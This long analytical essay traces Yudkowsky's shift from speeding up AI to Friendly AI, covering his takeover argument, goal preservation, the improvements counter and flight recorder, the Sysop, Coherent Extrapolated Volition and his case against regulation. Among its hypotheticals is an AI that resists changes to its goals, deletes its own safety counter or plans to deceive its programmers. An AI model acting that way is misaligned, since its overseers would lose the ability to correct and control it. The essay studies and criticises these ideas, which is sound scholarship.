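Yudkowsky and the Atkinses created the Singularity Institute in July 2000. According to a common account, they founded it to speed up AI and turned to safety only later. The January plan supports the first claim, because in it Yudkowsky wanted an institute to pay for the prototype and the final seed AI, and to support everyone else working towards the Singularity.

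Yudkowsky later added a note to the plan saying that the institute's creation had made much of it obsolete. The institute might not need an AI industry, and it intended to have a private team design the seed AI in three stages rather than develop it by open-source methods. The main reason he gave for the change was that he now understood seed AI better and thought it might take fewer resources, not that a private team would be safer. If that proved wrong, he would fall back on the original plan.

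When Yudkowsky revised the *Principles* on 19 April 2001, he wrote of "the invention of Friendly AI" as something that had already happened, and two months later he published *Creating Friendly AI*. If the founders began with only speed in mind, they added safety within about nine months. It is less clear whether Friendly AI was already one of their aims in July 2000, but even if it was, Yudkowsky came to safety after speed. Speed remained a goal, and the revised *Principles* still says that humanity's best chance of survival lies in "creating the Singularity as fast as possible".

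The same text shows him partway through changing his mind about morality. He recalled once being sure that "superintelligent meant super-ethical", which he now called "probably true". He had also believed that being ethical would mean kindness and love, but he now marked this "unknown". He wrote that Friendly AI had made things "a bit more complicated". He first published the page in January 2000 and revised it fifteen months later, so some of these doubts may be older than others.

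He also said that if morality turned out not to be objective, he would choose what he called Apotheosis, a life of endless growth for every human being. This was a substantial change from 1998, when he had assumed that every outcome would be worth zero without an objective morality, so he could leave that possibility out of his calculations. Now he preferred some outcomes to others even in that case, so he could no longer leave it out.

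In a world without objective morality, a seed AI could not discover the right goals by searching for them, and it would keep acting on whatever goals its programmers had given it. If Yudkowsky wanted humans to flourish, somebody would have to build a concern for humans into the machine. He did not set out these steps in the *Principles*, but they lead from his loss of confidence in objective morality to Friendly AI, and they require neither optimism about technology nor hostility to regulation. They support the explanation that the framing came from the technical argument, as long as that argument includes a view about what morality is.

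His later recollection agrees with the documents and points to the same mistake. In *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* (Yudkowsky, 2008), he says he had taken "a mysterious view of morality" and that in 1997 he had tried to argue that a superintelligence would be moral.

### Late 2002

The evidence for the last step is mostly recollection. Yudkowsky says in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008) that in late 2002 he looked back at the AI he had proposed in 1997 and saw what it "really would have done", so far as the proposal was coherent enough to do anything. He never had code ready to run, but he had intended to write it, and he compares this intention to planning to build a gun, load it, put it to his own head and pull the trigger.

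He had known about the problem of Friendly AI since 2001 at the latest, and he had kept going. One reason he gives is that people in the field respected those who had code, or who said they were ready to write it, and he did not want to admit that he was not ready. The more important reason is that he did not believe "on a gut level, that Nature was allowed to kill me". He compares himself to a teenager who doesn't wear a seat belt, although he says he always wore his.

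He attributes the change to an insight into what he calls optimisation, the search through many possibilities for one that meets a goal. He now thought that very few possible machines would turn out well, and that a designer who did not understand why was in effect buying a lottery ticket. Other would-be builders asked him how he could be so sure that they would not win. He remembers the technical insight coming before the change of attitude: "In that moment of realization, my childhood technophilia finally broke."

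Yudkowsky drew a rule from this: "I will not proceed until I know positively that the ground is safe". This rule is close to the strictest version of precaution that More described, which demands proof of harmlessness. Yudkowsky adopted it for his own work without asking a government to impose it on anyone.

He also changed his mind about rivals. He used to say, as others in the field did, that if a careful project slowed down to work on safety, a careless one would overtake it. After late 2002 he thought that being the best of the available projects offered no protection: "My gaze shook free of rivals, and I saw the sheer blank wall." He now paid less attention to competition, as the fifth step of the chain predicts, but he had become more pessimistic. Competition had mainly given him a reason to hurry, and he was no longer looking for one.

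Shane Legg, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind in 2010, objected to this in a comment on the essay. He thought solving Friendly AI would take longer than building the first powerful AI, so anyone who insisted on solving it first was unlikely to win. Another reader answered that there was no point in getting somewhere faster without knowing the outcome would be good. This is sound advice for a single team, which gains nothing by being first to build a machine that kills everyone, but other teams may ignore it. Even a perfect design for a safe AI would not help if somebody else had already built an unsafe one, so Legg's objection concerns a structural risk that better goals for one machine could not remove.

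In the comments, one reader also quoted a message that Yudkowsky wrote on 9 December 2002, but could not tell whether it came before or after the realisation. In it, Yudkowsky said he would like to see organisations working on human intelligence enhancement, given at least $100 million a year and some way to "resolve all the legal problems with the FDA". He wrote that humanity was not paying enough attention to support such projects, and that meanwhile "Moore's Law goes on ticking", meaning that computers kept getting faster. Around the time he says his technophilia broke, he still saw a regulator as an obstacle and felt that time was short.

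### What broke and what did not

"Technophilia" covers several beliefs, and Yudkowsky did not give them up together.

| Belief | When it changed | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's survival is not at stake | 1997 or 1998 | Recollection, consistent with his writing in 2000 |
| A superintelligence will find the right morality | Mostly between 1998 and 2001 | Documents and recollection |
| AI should come as fast as possible | Late 2002 | Recollection; he still urged speed in April 2001 |
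| Self-improving AI could take off very quickly | No change from 1998 to 2001 | Documents |
| Restricting technology usually does harm | No sign of change by 2008 | Documents and recollection |

The last belief matters most to the causal chain. In *Raised in Technophilia*, six years after the break, Yudkowsky wrote that he still did not think his younger self "was too wrong about what constituted a Bad Guy". The bad guys were the people who had once opposed smallpox vaccination and steam engines, along with their modern successors. He had instead lost what *Beyond the Reach of God* (Yudkowsky, 2008) calls "a disbelief in the Future's vulnerability", which was more a feeling than an opinion that everything would be all right in the end. Someone can lose that feeling and still believe that regulators do more harm than good.

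This makes late 2002 a useful test of whether one kind of optimism, confidence in the future, supported the goal-specification framing. When Yudkowsky's confidence collapsed, he became more attached to the framing, to the point of giving up writing code until he understood the problem. This suggests that the framing did not depend on his confidence. His case cannot test whether it depended on distrust of restriction, because he kept that distrust.

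That distrust may have mattered at a different point, in Yudkowsky's choice of how to respond to the danger. Once he doubted that a superintelligence would find the right morality unaided, it followed that either somebody had to give it good goals or nobody should build one. Joy had published the case for relinquishment in April 2000, when the plan was three months old and the institute did not yet exist. The argument about morality explains why Yudkowsky came to see an AI's goals as dangerous, but not why he set out in 2001 to design better goals as quickly as possible instead of joining Joy. Even after he stopped trusting his own designs, by his account he dealt with other people's by arguing with would-be builders one at a time.

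## How Friendly AI placed the danger in a system's goals

Once Yudkowsky doubted that a superintelligence would find the right morality unaided, he needed an account of what it would do instead. He published one in June 2001, in *Creating Friendly AI*. The argument lies scattered through a long document, but in order it runs roughly like this:

1. A mind's goals do not follow from its intelligence.
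2. A self-improving AI keeps the goals it has.
3. Almost any goal gives it a use for more matter, including the matter in human bodies.
4. The first such AI may become powerful enough to decide the future, and too quickly for anyone to correct it.
5. Everything therefore depends on its goals.

Someone could accept steps 1 to 3, which are about machines, and still expect a world of many AIs whose owners kept one another in check. Step 4 predicts that the world will have a single winner and no time to correct mistakes. Without those two predictions the conclusion would be weaker, because an AI's owners, its rivals and the law would matter as well as its goals.

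### Intelligence without kindness

A human who is punched on the nose wants to hit back before thinking about it. Yudkowsky imagined that a young AI, punched the same way, might decide only that it had better not stand there next time. To arrive at retaliation, it would have to work out that the blow was deliberate, that the attacker wanted to harm it, and that people attack less often when they expect the victim to hit back. Humans got the instinct to retaliate from evolution, but Yudkowsky wrote that instincts that complicated "don't just materialize spontaneously in source code".

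The same argument also implies that an AI would not become kind on its own. A traffic-control AI that valued only clear roads and punctual drivers might start running over pedestrians to speed up traffic. It could do this without any hostility toward pedestrians, simply because nobody had given it a reason to spare them.

In 1998 Yudkowsky had believed the opposite, and a footnote in *Creating Friendly AI* explains why he changed his mind. He had spent "at least one or two years" acting only on the possibility that an objective morality existed. He stopped when he realised that a machine might need "a certain amount of seed content" from its programmers even to find one. After that he could also accept that there might be none, and ask what would be worth wanting in that case. Because he wrote the footnote in 2001, it is better evidence of why he changed his mind than the 2008 essays are.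 The reason he gave does not involve the benefits of technology or the harm done by regulators.

### Why a machine would keep its goals

An AI that has three goals and judges its options by them would refuse to let its programmers delete the third. If it agreed, its future self would pursue only the other two, and the third would go unfulfilled. A Friendly AI would protect good goals by the same reasoning, and would turn down a cruel change to its goals because it could foresee cruel results.

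Yudkowsky argued that programmers cannot force a seed AI to stay Friendly, because it can read and rewrite its own code. If they add a rule that makes it believe the sky is green, it will eventually notice the anomaly and correct it. It would also correct a ban on harming humans if the ban did not fit its other goals. He concluded, "If the AI stops wanting to be Friendly, you've already lost." Anyone who accepts this argument will put little trust in locks, inhibitions or lists of laws, and will work mostly on the machine's goals.

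Step 3 is why a harmless-sounding goal can be fatal. Many of the same things, such as computing power, would help machines achieve very different goals. Converting the last planet into computers might improve an AI's results only very slightly, but even a slight improvement is worth having if the AI's goals give no weight to leaving the planet as it is. Exceptions include a goal that the AI can fully achieve and that nothing can undo, and the goal of ending its own existence.

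### One winner and no second attempt

To show how a program could gain physical power in step 4, Yudkowsky used the example of protein folding, the problem of predicting what shape a protein will take. A superhuman mind that solved it could order custom DNA from one commercial laboratory and have another turn the DNA into proteins. It could then have nanotechnology about as soon as the laboratories delivered.

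He also defended the step as a precaution. Someone forecasting a toll bridge's income should assume half the expected traffic, while the engineer should assume ten times the expected traffic, most of it fifteen-ton trucks. Likewise, he thought the designer of a Friendly AI should assume that the AI will improve within hours and that nobody will be able to shut it down. He added that, on a simple count, a 0.1 per cent chance of an AI with power over billions of lives should weigh as much as the certainty of a traffic controller with power over a few million.

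This is a good reason to plan for having no time to correct mistakes, but it does not support the prediction of a single winner. Yudkowsky's own table of assumptions lists a lone AI as the incautious assumption, and the cautious one is that there will be many AIs with different goals, any one of which could "severely damage humanity". The assumption of a single winner therefore rests on his forecast alone, and it is why the argument leaves out rivals, owners and the balance of power.

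The idea of runaway self-improvement is older than the Extropians. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues trace it to the mathematician I. J. Good, who proposed it in 1965.

### A goal the machine can be wrong about

Step 2 makes it harder to build a safe AI, because programmers make mistakes and an AI that protects its goals will also protect any mistakes in them. Yudkowsky proposed giving the AI a single top-level goal, Friendliness, and having it treat its own description of Friendliness as a hypothesis. It would value everything else, including its own improvement, only as a means to that goal.

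An AI could understand the goal of Friendliness in at least three ways. It could aim at whatever its concept of Friendliness contains, and then it could succeed by changing the concept to something easier. It could aim at the description its programmers wrote, and then it would defend that description against their corrections. Or it could aim at something outside itself that the description only approximates. The third kind of AI has a reason to accept correction. If it is 90 per cent sure that a plan fits its description of Friendliness, and 90 per cent sure that the description is right, it can count on only an 81 per cent chance that the plan is Friendly. Asking the programmers could improve the odds.

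Yudkowsky illustrated the difference with a programmer who tells an AI to love its mommy and daddy. The AI takes this to mean that it should turn the universe into copies of the programmer. If its goal is fixed, it rejects any correction, because a correction would mean fewer copies. If it aims instead for the programmer to be satisfied with its goals, it offers to rewire the programmer's brain. A better design accepts the correction, but by then it has turned the American Midwest into copies. The best version knows that it has misunderstood its goals before and that a ten-second delay would do very little harm, so it asks the programmer before acting.

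The AI would treat what its programmers tell it as evidence. Suppose it starts out 90 per cent confident that some action is Friendly. Yudkowsky pictured this as 100,000 possible worlds and made assumptions about how often the programmers would comment, and how often they would be wrong:

| What the programmers tell the AI | Worlds where the action is Friendly | Worlds where it is not | Chance that the action is Friendly |
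|---|---|---|---|
| It is Friendly | 72,000 | 100 | 99.86% |
| It is not Friendly | 9 | 9,000 | 0.10% |
| Nothing | 17,991 | 900 | 95.24% |

The AI calculates the last figure in each row by dividing the number of Friendly worlds by the total for that row. A single objection is enough to overturn a confident opinion. Silence counts as mild approval, because these programmers are more likely to speak up about a bad action than a good one.

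The calculation depends on the programmers knowing what Friendliness is, and the AI believes they do because they told it so. If they were lying or deluded, further statements from them would not help, because those would come from the same source. Yudkowsky called this circularity "irreducible and real", though not fatal. The programmers also lose influence as the AI grows, because once it can predict everything they will tell it, it learns nothing from hearing them say it.

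He therefore wanted the AI to consider the reasons behind the programmers' words, starting with spelling mistakes. For example, if a programmer types that the AI has been "Fierndly" and then corrects the word, the AI learns that what people type can differ from what they mean. Later it would learn to make the same allowance for false beliefs and bad reasoning, and finally for errors in its own design. He hoped it could then repair a mistake in the theory of Friendly AI itself.

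Yudkowsky also had to decide whose reasons should count. He divided a person into three layers: the mental machinery that nearly all humans share, abilities that vary along a bell curve, and individual beliefs and memories. He wanted to ground the AI's goals in the first two layers and leave out the programmers' personalities. He argued that if the AI combined the shared desires of all humans, selfish desires would mostly cancel out, because each person's selfishness favours somebody different. Altruistic desires would reinforce one another, as light waves do in a laser.

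He compared this with two children dividing a candy bar, where one wants all of it and the other wants to split it equally. Giving the first child three-quarters would not be a fair compromise, because the equal split was already fair. In the same way, if 95 per cent of humanity favoured equal shares and the other 5 per cent each wanted the entire Solar System, the result would still be equal shares.

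This works for desires that name a particular person, but it would not cancel a prejudice that most people share, or a wish that most people have at the expense of a few. People who write constitutions deal with that problem through rights, courts and elections. Yudkowsky made it part of the AI's design, proposing to settle the most basic questions of fairness by a majority vote of this combined humanity.

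### The Riemann case taken apart

An AI with the right top-level goal could still turn the Solar System into computers to prove the Riemann Hypothesis. It might be seeking the proof as a favour to someone, and fail to look far enough ahead to notice that its plan would kill that person. Yudkowsky was not very worried about this, because the AI could check how many grams of matter a plan would affect and think longer about plans that would affect a lot. He also thought that a machine clever enough to dismantle planets would see the problem, and that programmers would probably notice many smaller blunders in the laboratory first.

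The catastrophe Yudkowsky took seriously happens when programmers make a mathematical proof the AI's top-level goal. They want the proof so that they can tell somebody the answer, and they would not kill six billion people to get it. The AI receives the goal without this context, so more intelligence only makes it better at the wrong task. Yudkowsky called the error "sheer gibbering stupidity", but thought subtler versions were common among people who wanted to control AIs. They would take a rule they valued for some further reason and try to make it absolute by leaving out the reason.

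He had now traced the failure to the moment when a goal passes from a person to a machine and loses its context. This explains how a well-meaning person could cause a disaster, but not why anyone would be so careless. Haste, rivalry or a small budget could be part of the reason.

Yudkowsky knew about some of these pressures. He wrote that a charity could add safeguards long before it needed them, while researchers in a company might have little say over how much time they spent on safety. A company would not want its data-mining system to argue with the chief executive about layoffs. He advised companies to start with the 10 per cent of Friendliness content that would provide 90 per cent of the benefit. He also described a "flight recorder" that would let programmers reconstruct any moment in the AI's thinking, and so catch it forming a plan to deceive them, but he doubted that even the Singularity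 Institute could afford one at first. His design therefore treats commercial incentives as limits on how much safety work a project can do, not as a source of danger that somebody might remove. This gives some support to the fifth step of the causal chain.

### The improvements counter

When Douglas Lenat first switched on Eurisko, only the program's limited capability prevented a hard takeoff. Yudkowsky compared this with the Manhattan Project, whose scientists took the risk of igniting the atmosphere seriously enough to calculate its probability, reportedly three in a million. He found it disturbing that, as far as he knew, nobody had considered Eurisko a risk.

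His minimum safeguard for any self-improving program was a counter of the improvements that programmers had not yet checked. After looking the system over, programmers would press a button to approve the changes so far. If a system that normally made 1,000 improvements to itself a day reached 50,000 unchecked improvements, it would stop improving itself and call the programmers. Some automatic learning might continue, so at 51,000 it would save its state and shut down.

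At the normal rate, the system could run for 50 days before it reached the first limit, so the programmers could safely take a two-week holiday. If it sped up to 10,000 improvements an hour, it would have to stop after five hours. At a million an hour, it would have to stop after three minutes. If it carried on at that rate anyway, it would shut down 3.6 seconds later. The program therefore has to check the counter at every improvement, because an hourly check could come too late.

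Yudkowsky pointed out that the counter did not measure the size of each improvement, so a system might become superintelligent within the first 50,000. An AI that could read its own code might also delete the counter, believing it was a bug, so an AI that capable would have to want to stop. In his illustration, the value it placed on further growth would fall from +1,000 to −100 at the first limit and to −10,000 at the second. He suggested adding an emergency shutdown in ordinary code at 51,050 improvements for an AI of middling intelligence, in case the goals failed.

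The counter is a speed limit, so Yudkowsky's dislike of restriction did not extend to restrictions that programmers placed on their own machines. But it gives the extra time to the programmers. If a takeoff began while the public was still unprepared, he wanted the project to call a safety adviser whom the Singularity Institute hoped to employ. He wanted the adviser to tell no one else, not even him. He feared a "global apocalyptic panic", though he thought a calmer society might be able to go through a takeoff in public.

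The technical argument does not require this secrecy. If programmers have time to answer a call, they may also have time to call an independent inspector or a government. Yudkowsky left outsiders off the list because of how he expected them to behave, so his distrust of public reactions affected the design.

### One AI over the Solar System

Most people would object to giving any person or machine so much power. Yudkowsky thought this objection came from human psychology, and he traced its origin with a story about four people who want to lead a tribe. One admits that he wants the privileges. Another promises to do as well as anybody else. A third lies about how much good she would do, and the tribe may catch her. The fourth, who is the most successful, sincerely but wrongly believes that he would do far more good than his rivals. Over many generations, evolution favours people who seek power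 and sincerely believe they are doing it for others. An AI without such ancestors would not have this bias, so a rule against concentrating power might be pointless for machines even if it is right for humans.

He also separated physical power from social power, since a machine might be able to do anything to anyone and still never give orders. But he wrote that the conclusion was "strictly contingent" on the claim that power corrupts only humans.

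However, an AI does not need ambition to gather power, because, according to step 3, power is useful for almost any goal. Yudkowsky accepted this and considered it the main reason to get the goals right. This changed the old political question of who can safely hold power into a question about what the holder wants.

Yudkowsky's most extreme example was the "Sysop", short for system operator, an AI that would act as an operating system for all the matter in the Solar System. It would be something between a wish-granting genie and a law of physics. The Sysop would make it physically impossible to kill, injure or alter another person without their permission, but would otherwise leave everyone free. In his version, each living human could become a digital mind with a six-billionth share of the Solar System, or stay on Earth. Money would make no difference, because a superintelligence "doesn't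 care how many green pieces of paper you own".

Yudkowsky preferred a single overseer because he did not think many separate communities would stay at peace, as those of the digital people do in Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora*. If weapons were stronger than defences, one aggressive AI could destroy everyone not protected by an existing superintelligence. If defences were stronger, nobody could rescue the victims of a community whose rulers created people in order to torture them. As more AIs appeared, a malevolent one would turn up sooner or later.

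So he had considered war, tyranny and inequality, and he expected one well-designed set of goals to deal with all of them. He even thought that a Friendly AI, rather than its programmers, should decide whether to have an overseer. It would decide based on its goals and the facts, and would choose many independent AIs instead if they turned out to be safer.

The rules of this imagined world forbid force and allow almost everything else, which makes them recognisably libertarian. The idea that the danger lies in the machine's goals does not depend on these rules, since anyone who wanted a machine to guarantee equality or obey parliament would also have had to get its goals right.

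### Coherent Extrapolated Volition

Three years later, in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) revised his account of what a Friendly AI should aim at. He began with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, although the diamond is in box B. Giving Fred the box he asked for would not help him. Yudkowsky used "volition" to mean what Fred would choose if he knew where the diamond was.

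He proposed that the first superintelligence do the same for humanity. It would estimate what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up further together. It would then act where these predicted wishes agreed.

The AI would have to allow for several kinds of uncertainty. A person's future wishes may be unpredictable, which Yudkowsky called spread. They may be contradictory, which he called muddle, as when someone would complain if denied a banana but would not want it once they had it. They may also be so far from the person's present views that the person would struggle to understand them, which he called distance. In measuring agreement between people, the AI would consider the strength and clarity of their wishes as well as their numbers, so a clear, strong wish held by 10 per cent might outweigh a weak, muddled one held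 by 60 per cent.

Preventing something would require less agreement than bringing it about. Suppose that people's distant future selves would probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons that nobody alive can understand. The AI should probably stop people from destroying cheesecake, but it should not fill everyone's life with it. Within two days of writing this, Yudkowsky decided that such rules might make the first version of the system too hard to replace, and he mostly set them aside.

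Yudkowsky wanted the first version of the system to be replaceable because its main job was to find out what people would like to run instead. If humanity wanted nothing coherent, he thought the attempt should fail visibly and harmlessly. The programmers could also appoint a "Last Judge" to look at the predicted outcome and answer yes or no, which would let them switch the system off but not steer it. If the first version gave an unacceptable answer, he would allow them perhaps three attempts. Choosing among three options conveys log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits of information, and he thought programmers should have no more influence over the future than that.

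A libertarian reader objected that such a system could let the majority coerce individuals. Yudkowsky agreed, saying that if 80 per cent of people turned out to be selfish even on reflection, they might vote to exclude the other 20 per cent. He still refused to write a bill of rights into the first version. If he listed ten rights, he wrote, "I would get at least three Wrong". He argued that a collective system could choose individual rights, whereas a system that began with individual rights could never move to collective decisions. He recalled once being a libertarian who ruled out "even the smallest nonconsensual touch", but wrote that he was no longer sure.

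Between 2001 and 2004, Yudkowsky became less libertarian about what an AI should protect, but he still located the danger in its goals. This is some evidence that the framing did not depend on his politics. The evidence is limited because he was discussing the rules of a world after the Singularity, and someone can doubt libertarian rules for that world and still distrust present-day regulators.

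Yudkowsky thought the hardest problem was the technical one of building an AI whose lasting goal would not automatically lead it to wipe out humanity. Choosing a good goal came second. An AI trained to make people smile, for example, might fill the Solar System with tiny smiling faces. Until somebody solved the technical problem, he wrote, the designer's intentions "will be irrelevant to the outcome". This was partly why he advised people not to fight over an AI's design.

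That reasoning holds only while nobody knows how to set an AI's goals. Once somebody learns how, the intentions of whoever controls the AI become extremely important, so technical progress makes the political problem more urgent. Yudkowsky recognised part of this when he warned that most successful revolutions then fail at "being nice", and that an AI project could fail in the same way.

Yudkowsky (2006) then drafted a chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Oxford University Press, 2008). The chapter opens with the claim that the greatest danger of AI is that "people conclude too early that they understand it", and it divides failures into technical and philosophical ones. The 2004 paper has an example of each. The AI that produces smiling faces is a technical failure, because its programmers never intended that result. In the philosophical failure, programmers solve the technical problems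 and get robots that protect people from all harm and distress but take away their liberty.

In both cases the builders mean well. A dictator who built an AI that let him rule the world would not fit easily under either label. Everyone else might call the result a philosophical failure, but he would have got what he wanted. The companies in a race are also hard to place, since each might understand the danger and build anyway for fear of the others.

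### Where the argument needs optimism

Optimism about technology can mean believing that it will be powerful or that it will be good. The diagnosis depends only on the first belief, and mostly in step 4. Transhumanists may have found a sudden takeoff easier to believe in, but people who dread a technology can also believe it will be powerful, as Bill Joy presumably did when he proposed relinquishment.

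Yudkowsky accepted step 1 only after losing some of his optimism, and steps 2 and 3 make no assumption about whether technology benefits anyone.

The second kind of optimism matters when deciding what to do. If everything depends on the first superintelligence's goals, people could conclude that nobody should build one. To recommend building it, Yudkowsky had to believe that programmers could get the goals right, and in 2001 he did. He wanted to look back on a victory won "cleanly, easily, and with plenty of safety margin", and in the policy chapter he guessed that Friendliness would take at most a tenth of the programming time needed for the rest of the AI. By 2004 he was much gloomier, writing that the Earth was "scheduled to vanish in a puff of tiny smiley faces". He still wanted to build a Friendly AI, but he was no longer confident that it would be easy.

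One of his reasons for continuing required no optimism. There was a "plentiful supply" of careless people trying to build AI, and faster computers made their task easier every year. Even someone who wanted nobody to ever create a superintelligence might want a Friendly one to come first if the alternative was an unfriendly one. But this assumes that nobody could stop the careless builders, and an argument about machines' goals cannot establish that.

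## Why regulation and relinquishment were ruled out

Chapter 6 of *Creating Friendly AI* gives Yudkowsky's reasons for rejecting regulation and relinquishment, which he marked with a minus sign, and for preferring selective support, which he marked with a plus. The same signs appear in the contents list in Yudkowsky's *"Friendly AI" appears at last!* (2001), an April email announcing a draft, so he had made up his mind at least two months before the June publication. The chapter is the most direct written evidence for the second and third steps of the causal chain, from the drawbacks of restriction to setting law and politics aside. Some of its arguments are practical and would apply however sensible the people calling for restrictions were, while others depend on a low opinion of those people.

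### What Joy proposed

Bill Joy was chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems and had worked on the ideas behind the programming language Java. In his *Wired* article "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", Joy (2000) argued that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics were more dangerous than nuclear weapons in two respects. Their products might copy themselves, so a single accident could spread across the world. And companies were developing these technologies for profit, whereas governments had developed nuclear weapons in their own laboratories. He thought an intelligent robot might be possible by 2030.

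Joy also considered colonising space, which would leave most people behind, and building defensive shields, which he expected to be at least as dangerous as the things they were meant to stop. He therefore proposed relinquishment, by "limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge".

Joy cited biological weapons as his precedent for relinquishment. The United States had unilaterally stopped developing them because they were hard to invent but easy for others to copy, and international conventions later banned biological and chemical weapons. Joy called verification difficult but "not an unsolvable" problem, though he admitted that nuclear weapons had been easier to monitor because tests release radioactivity. Under his proposal, inspectors would examine commercial laboratories and computer networks, so companies would lose some secrecy and individuals some privacy. Scientists would adopt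 a code of conduct like the Hippocratic oath and report colleagues who broke it.

The precedent is weaker than Joy made it sound, because the Soviet Union signed the biological weapons convention and then ran a large secret weapons programme in breach of it. Still, Joy had at least thought about enforcement. He also worried about an arms race, which hardly appears in the Riemann Hypothesis story. He called it "perhaps the greatest risk" and thought habit, desire and the economic system would drive it.

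The Extropians answered Joy within weeks. Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000) put him in a "procession of theocrats, autocrats, and technocrats" who had attacked the pursuit of knowledge. More's press release *Extropy Institute responds to Bill Joy* (2000) called relinquishment unethical and said it would "shift power into dangerous hands". Others rejected Joy's proposal for reasons unrelated to Extropian ideas. Foresight Institute's *MIT's Dertouzos replies to Bill Joy* quotes the computer scientist Michael Dertouzos, who asked how anybody could judge future technologies when people still could not say whether cars had been good on balance. He also doubted that faster chips would make machines smarter.

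### Whether anyone could stop AI

Yudkowsky first objected to Joy's use of "we". If humanity were united enough to give up AI, he wrote, it could more easily end world hunger or make every country a liberal democracy. He also distinguished technologies that a society can keep rare, such as cloning, from those he called catalytic, such as AI and nanotechnology. A ban on AI would have to work everywhere and forever, because a single superintelligence might change the world in a way that a few illegal clones would not.

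Joy had partly conceded this. He knew that people had not agreed, but wrote that the future would be much less dangerous "if we could agree, as a species". The two men differed over whether it was worth trying to reach agreement.

Yudkowsky's second objection was that computers would keep getting faster. In March 2001 a single chip could perform about a billion operations a second, and that speed was doubling every couple of years. He thought the intelligence needed to create an AI was far above human ability but slowly falling as computers improved. Somebody would create AI when it fell to the level of the most capable project. If the law-abiding projects stopped, it would keep falling until AI was within reach of a country that ignored the ban, then a smaller group, then "a lone hacker in a basement".

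Making an AI Friendly would not get easier in the same way, because he thought it depended on understanding rather than computing power. Each year of delay would therefore make it easier to build an AI, but not much easier to build a safe one.

This argument depends on two assumptions, not on liking technology or disliking governments. The first is that nobody can slow the growth of computing power. Yudkowsky said that before believing in a policy to slow it, he would want to see the whole world give up nuclear weapons as a test case. But making advanced chips requires large, expensive factories, which governments can find more easily than they can find programmers. The second is that a ban on AI would also stop work on Friendliness. Yudkowsky expected a ban to "completely cripple" the spread of the theory among academics. That might be true of a ban on all AI research, but a government could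 ban building the most powerful machines and still allow research on how to make them safe.

He also used invented numbers to illustrate the danger of wishful thinking. In his example, people can either accept a 20 per cent risk of catastrophe or try a plan that has a 5 per cent chance of eliminating the risk and otherwise leaves them with a 90 per cent risk. The plan may feel safer because it might eliminate the risk, but its total risk is 0.95 × 90 per cent, or 85.5 per cent.

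With the other figures unchanged, a ban would need more than a 78 per cent chance of working to be a better choice than trying to build a Friendly AI. But if the attempt to build a Friendly AI carried a risk above 85.5 per cent, even a ban with a 5 per cent chance of success would be worth trying. The case against relinquishment therefore depends on both how likely Friendly AI is to succeed and how likely a ban is to fail. In 2001 Yudkowsky was optimistic about Friendly AI. He later came to think disaster was almost certain if anyone built a superintelligence, and he then supported an international ban.

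### Whether a law could make AI safe

Regulation is more modest than relinquishment because it would let people build AI under rules. Yudkowsky thought humanity's main existing protection was that the most advanced projects would have the brightest researchers, who were also the most likely to solve the problem of Friendliness. He thought a committee would impose its own ideas on people who understood the subject better.

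His own forecast undermines this argument because it makes the protection he relied on temporary. As computers improve, he wrote, building an AI will come to require much less genius than making it Friendly. If money then matters more than intelligence, the richest project will lead, and safety will depend on how widely AI researchers have accepted a workable theory of Friendliness.

Yudkowsky also considered a review board of distinguished scientists. To do any good, the board would only have to understand Friendliness better than the least competent of the leading projects, not better than the best or even the average researchers. But he expected the confusion it caused everywhere else to outweigh the benefit in that one case.

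Yudkowsky's best argument against regulation was that compliance would be hard to verify. The Foresight Institute, which promotes nanotechnology, had recommended that self-replicating devices carry their blueprints in encrypted form, so that any copying error would make the blueprint useless. An inspector could check this fairly easily and could, with more effort, check whether an AI treated its description of Friendliness as a hypothesis. But no inspector could tell whether the programmers had been honest with themselves when they explained their values to the machine. Yudkowsky compared such a law to one requiring programmers to write modular code, which is divided into sensible, separate parts. Programmers who did not understand modularity would write code that only looked modular.

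Yudkowsky concluded that no law could both be enforceable in court and guarantee a Friendly AI. He was probably right, but a guarantee is an unusually high standard for a law. Building codes save lives without guaranteeing that a building will stand. Yudkowsky had himself designed safeguards that an inspector could look for, such as a counter that halts a program after too many unchecked improvements. A law requiring the counter would not make an AI Friendly, but by his own reasoning it would make a sudden takeoff less likely to catch the programmers unprepared.

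Yudkowsky thought law was useless because the danger lay in a machine's goals, which depend on details that no inspector can see. Someone who thought the danger lay in the number of competing projects, or in who owned the largest computers, would have had something for inspectors to check. In the verification argument, then, the goal-specification framing came first and the rejection of law followed from it, which reverses the third and fourth steps of the causal chain.

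### The people who wanted restrictions

Yudkowsky opened the chapter by describing people who "flinch away from the very idea of the technology" and then need to believe that somebody can stop it. He returned to this reaction several times. He attributed relinquishment to a "will to meddle" and a wish not to think about unpleasant possibilities. He wrote that its supporters would probably not notice if they were making an unfriendly AI more likely, "nor are they likely to care".

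He expected public campaigns against AI to spread the idea that machines would hate humans or want to dominate them. People would then demand unbreakable rules, like the laws Isaac Asimov gave the robots in his science fiction, and regard anything more flexible as a loophole. A group that campaigned without making these mistakes could do less damage, but he thought it "spectacularly unlikely" that one would ever exist.

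Yudkowsky's objection to regulation came partly from experience. He said he had heard many proposals for compulsory safety features, all of them supposed to be "unbreakable", "absolute" or something similar. A law written in 2001 would probably have looked much the same. He allowed that Congress might come to understand the theory of Friendly AI, but he wanted to see that happen before relying on it.

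But the description does not fit Joy well. Joy wanted a discussion among people "not predisposed to fear or favor technology for its own sake", and he had thought about inspection, privacy and trade secrets. Yudkowsky cited Joy's article only to object to the word "we", and did not address the biological weapons precedent or the proposals for verification. Yudkowsky's criticism about planning for failure was stronger, since Joy called relinquishment the only realistic alternative and did not say what to do if somebody built the machines anyway. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard soon made an informed case for regulation.

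Yudkowsky hoped to persuade rival AI projects to adopt his theory by talking to them, but he expected legislators to misunderstand it. Researchers had better technical training than legislators, but they also had careers, investors and reputations at stake. He gave builders the benefit of the doubt and withheld it from regulators, as the second step of the chain predicts.

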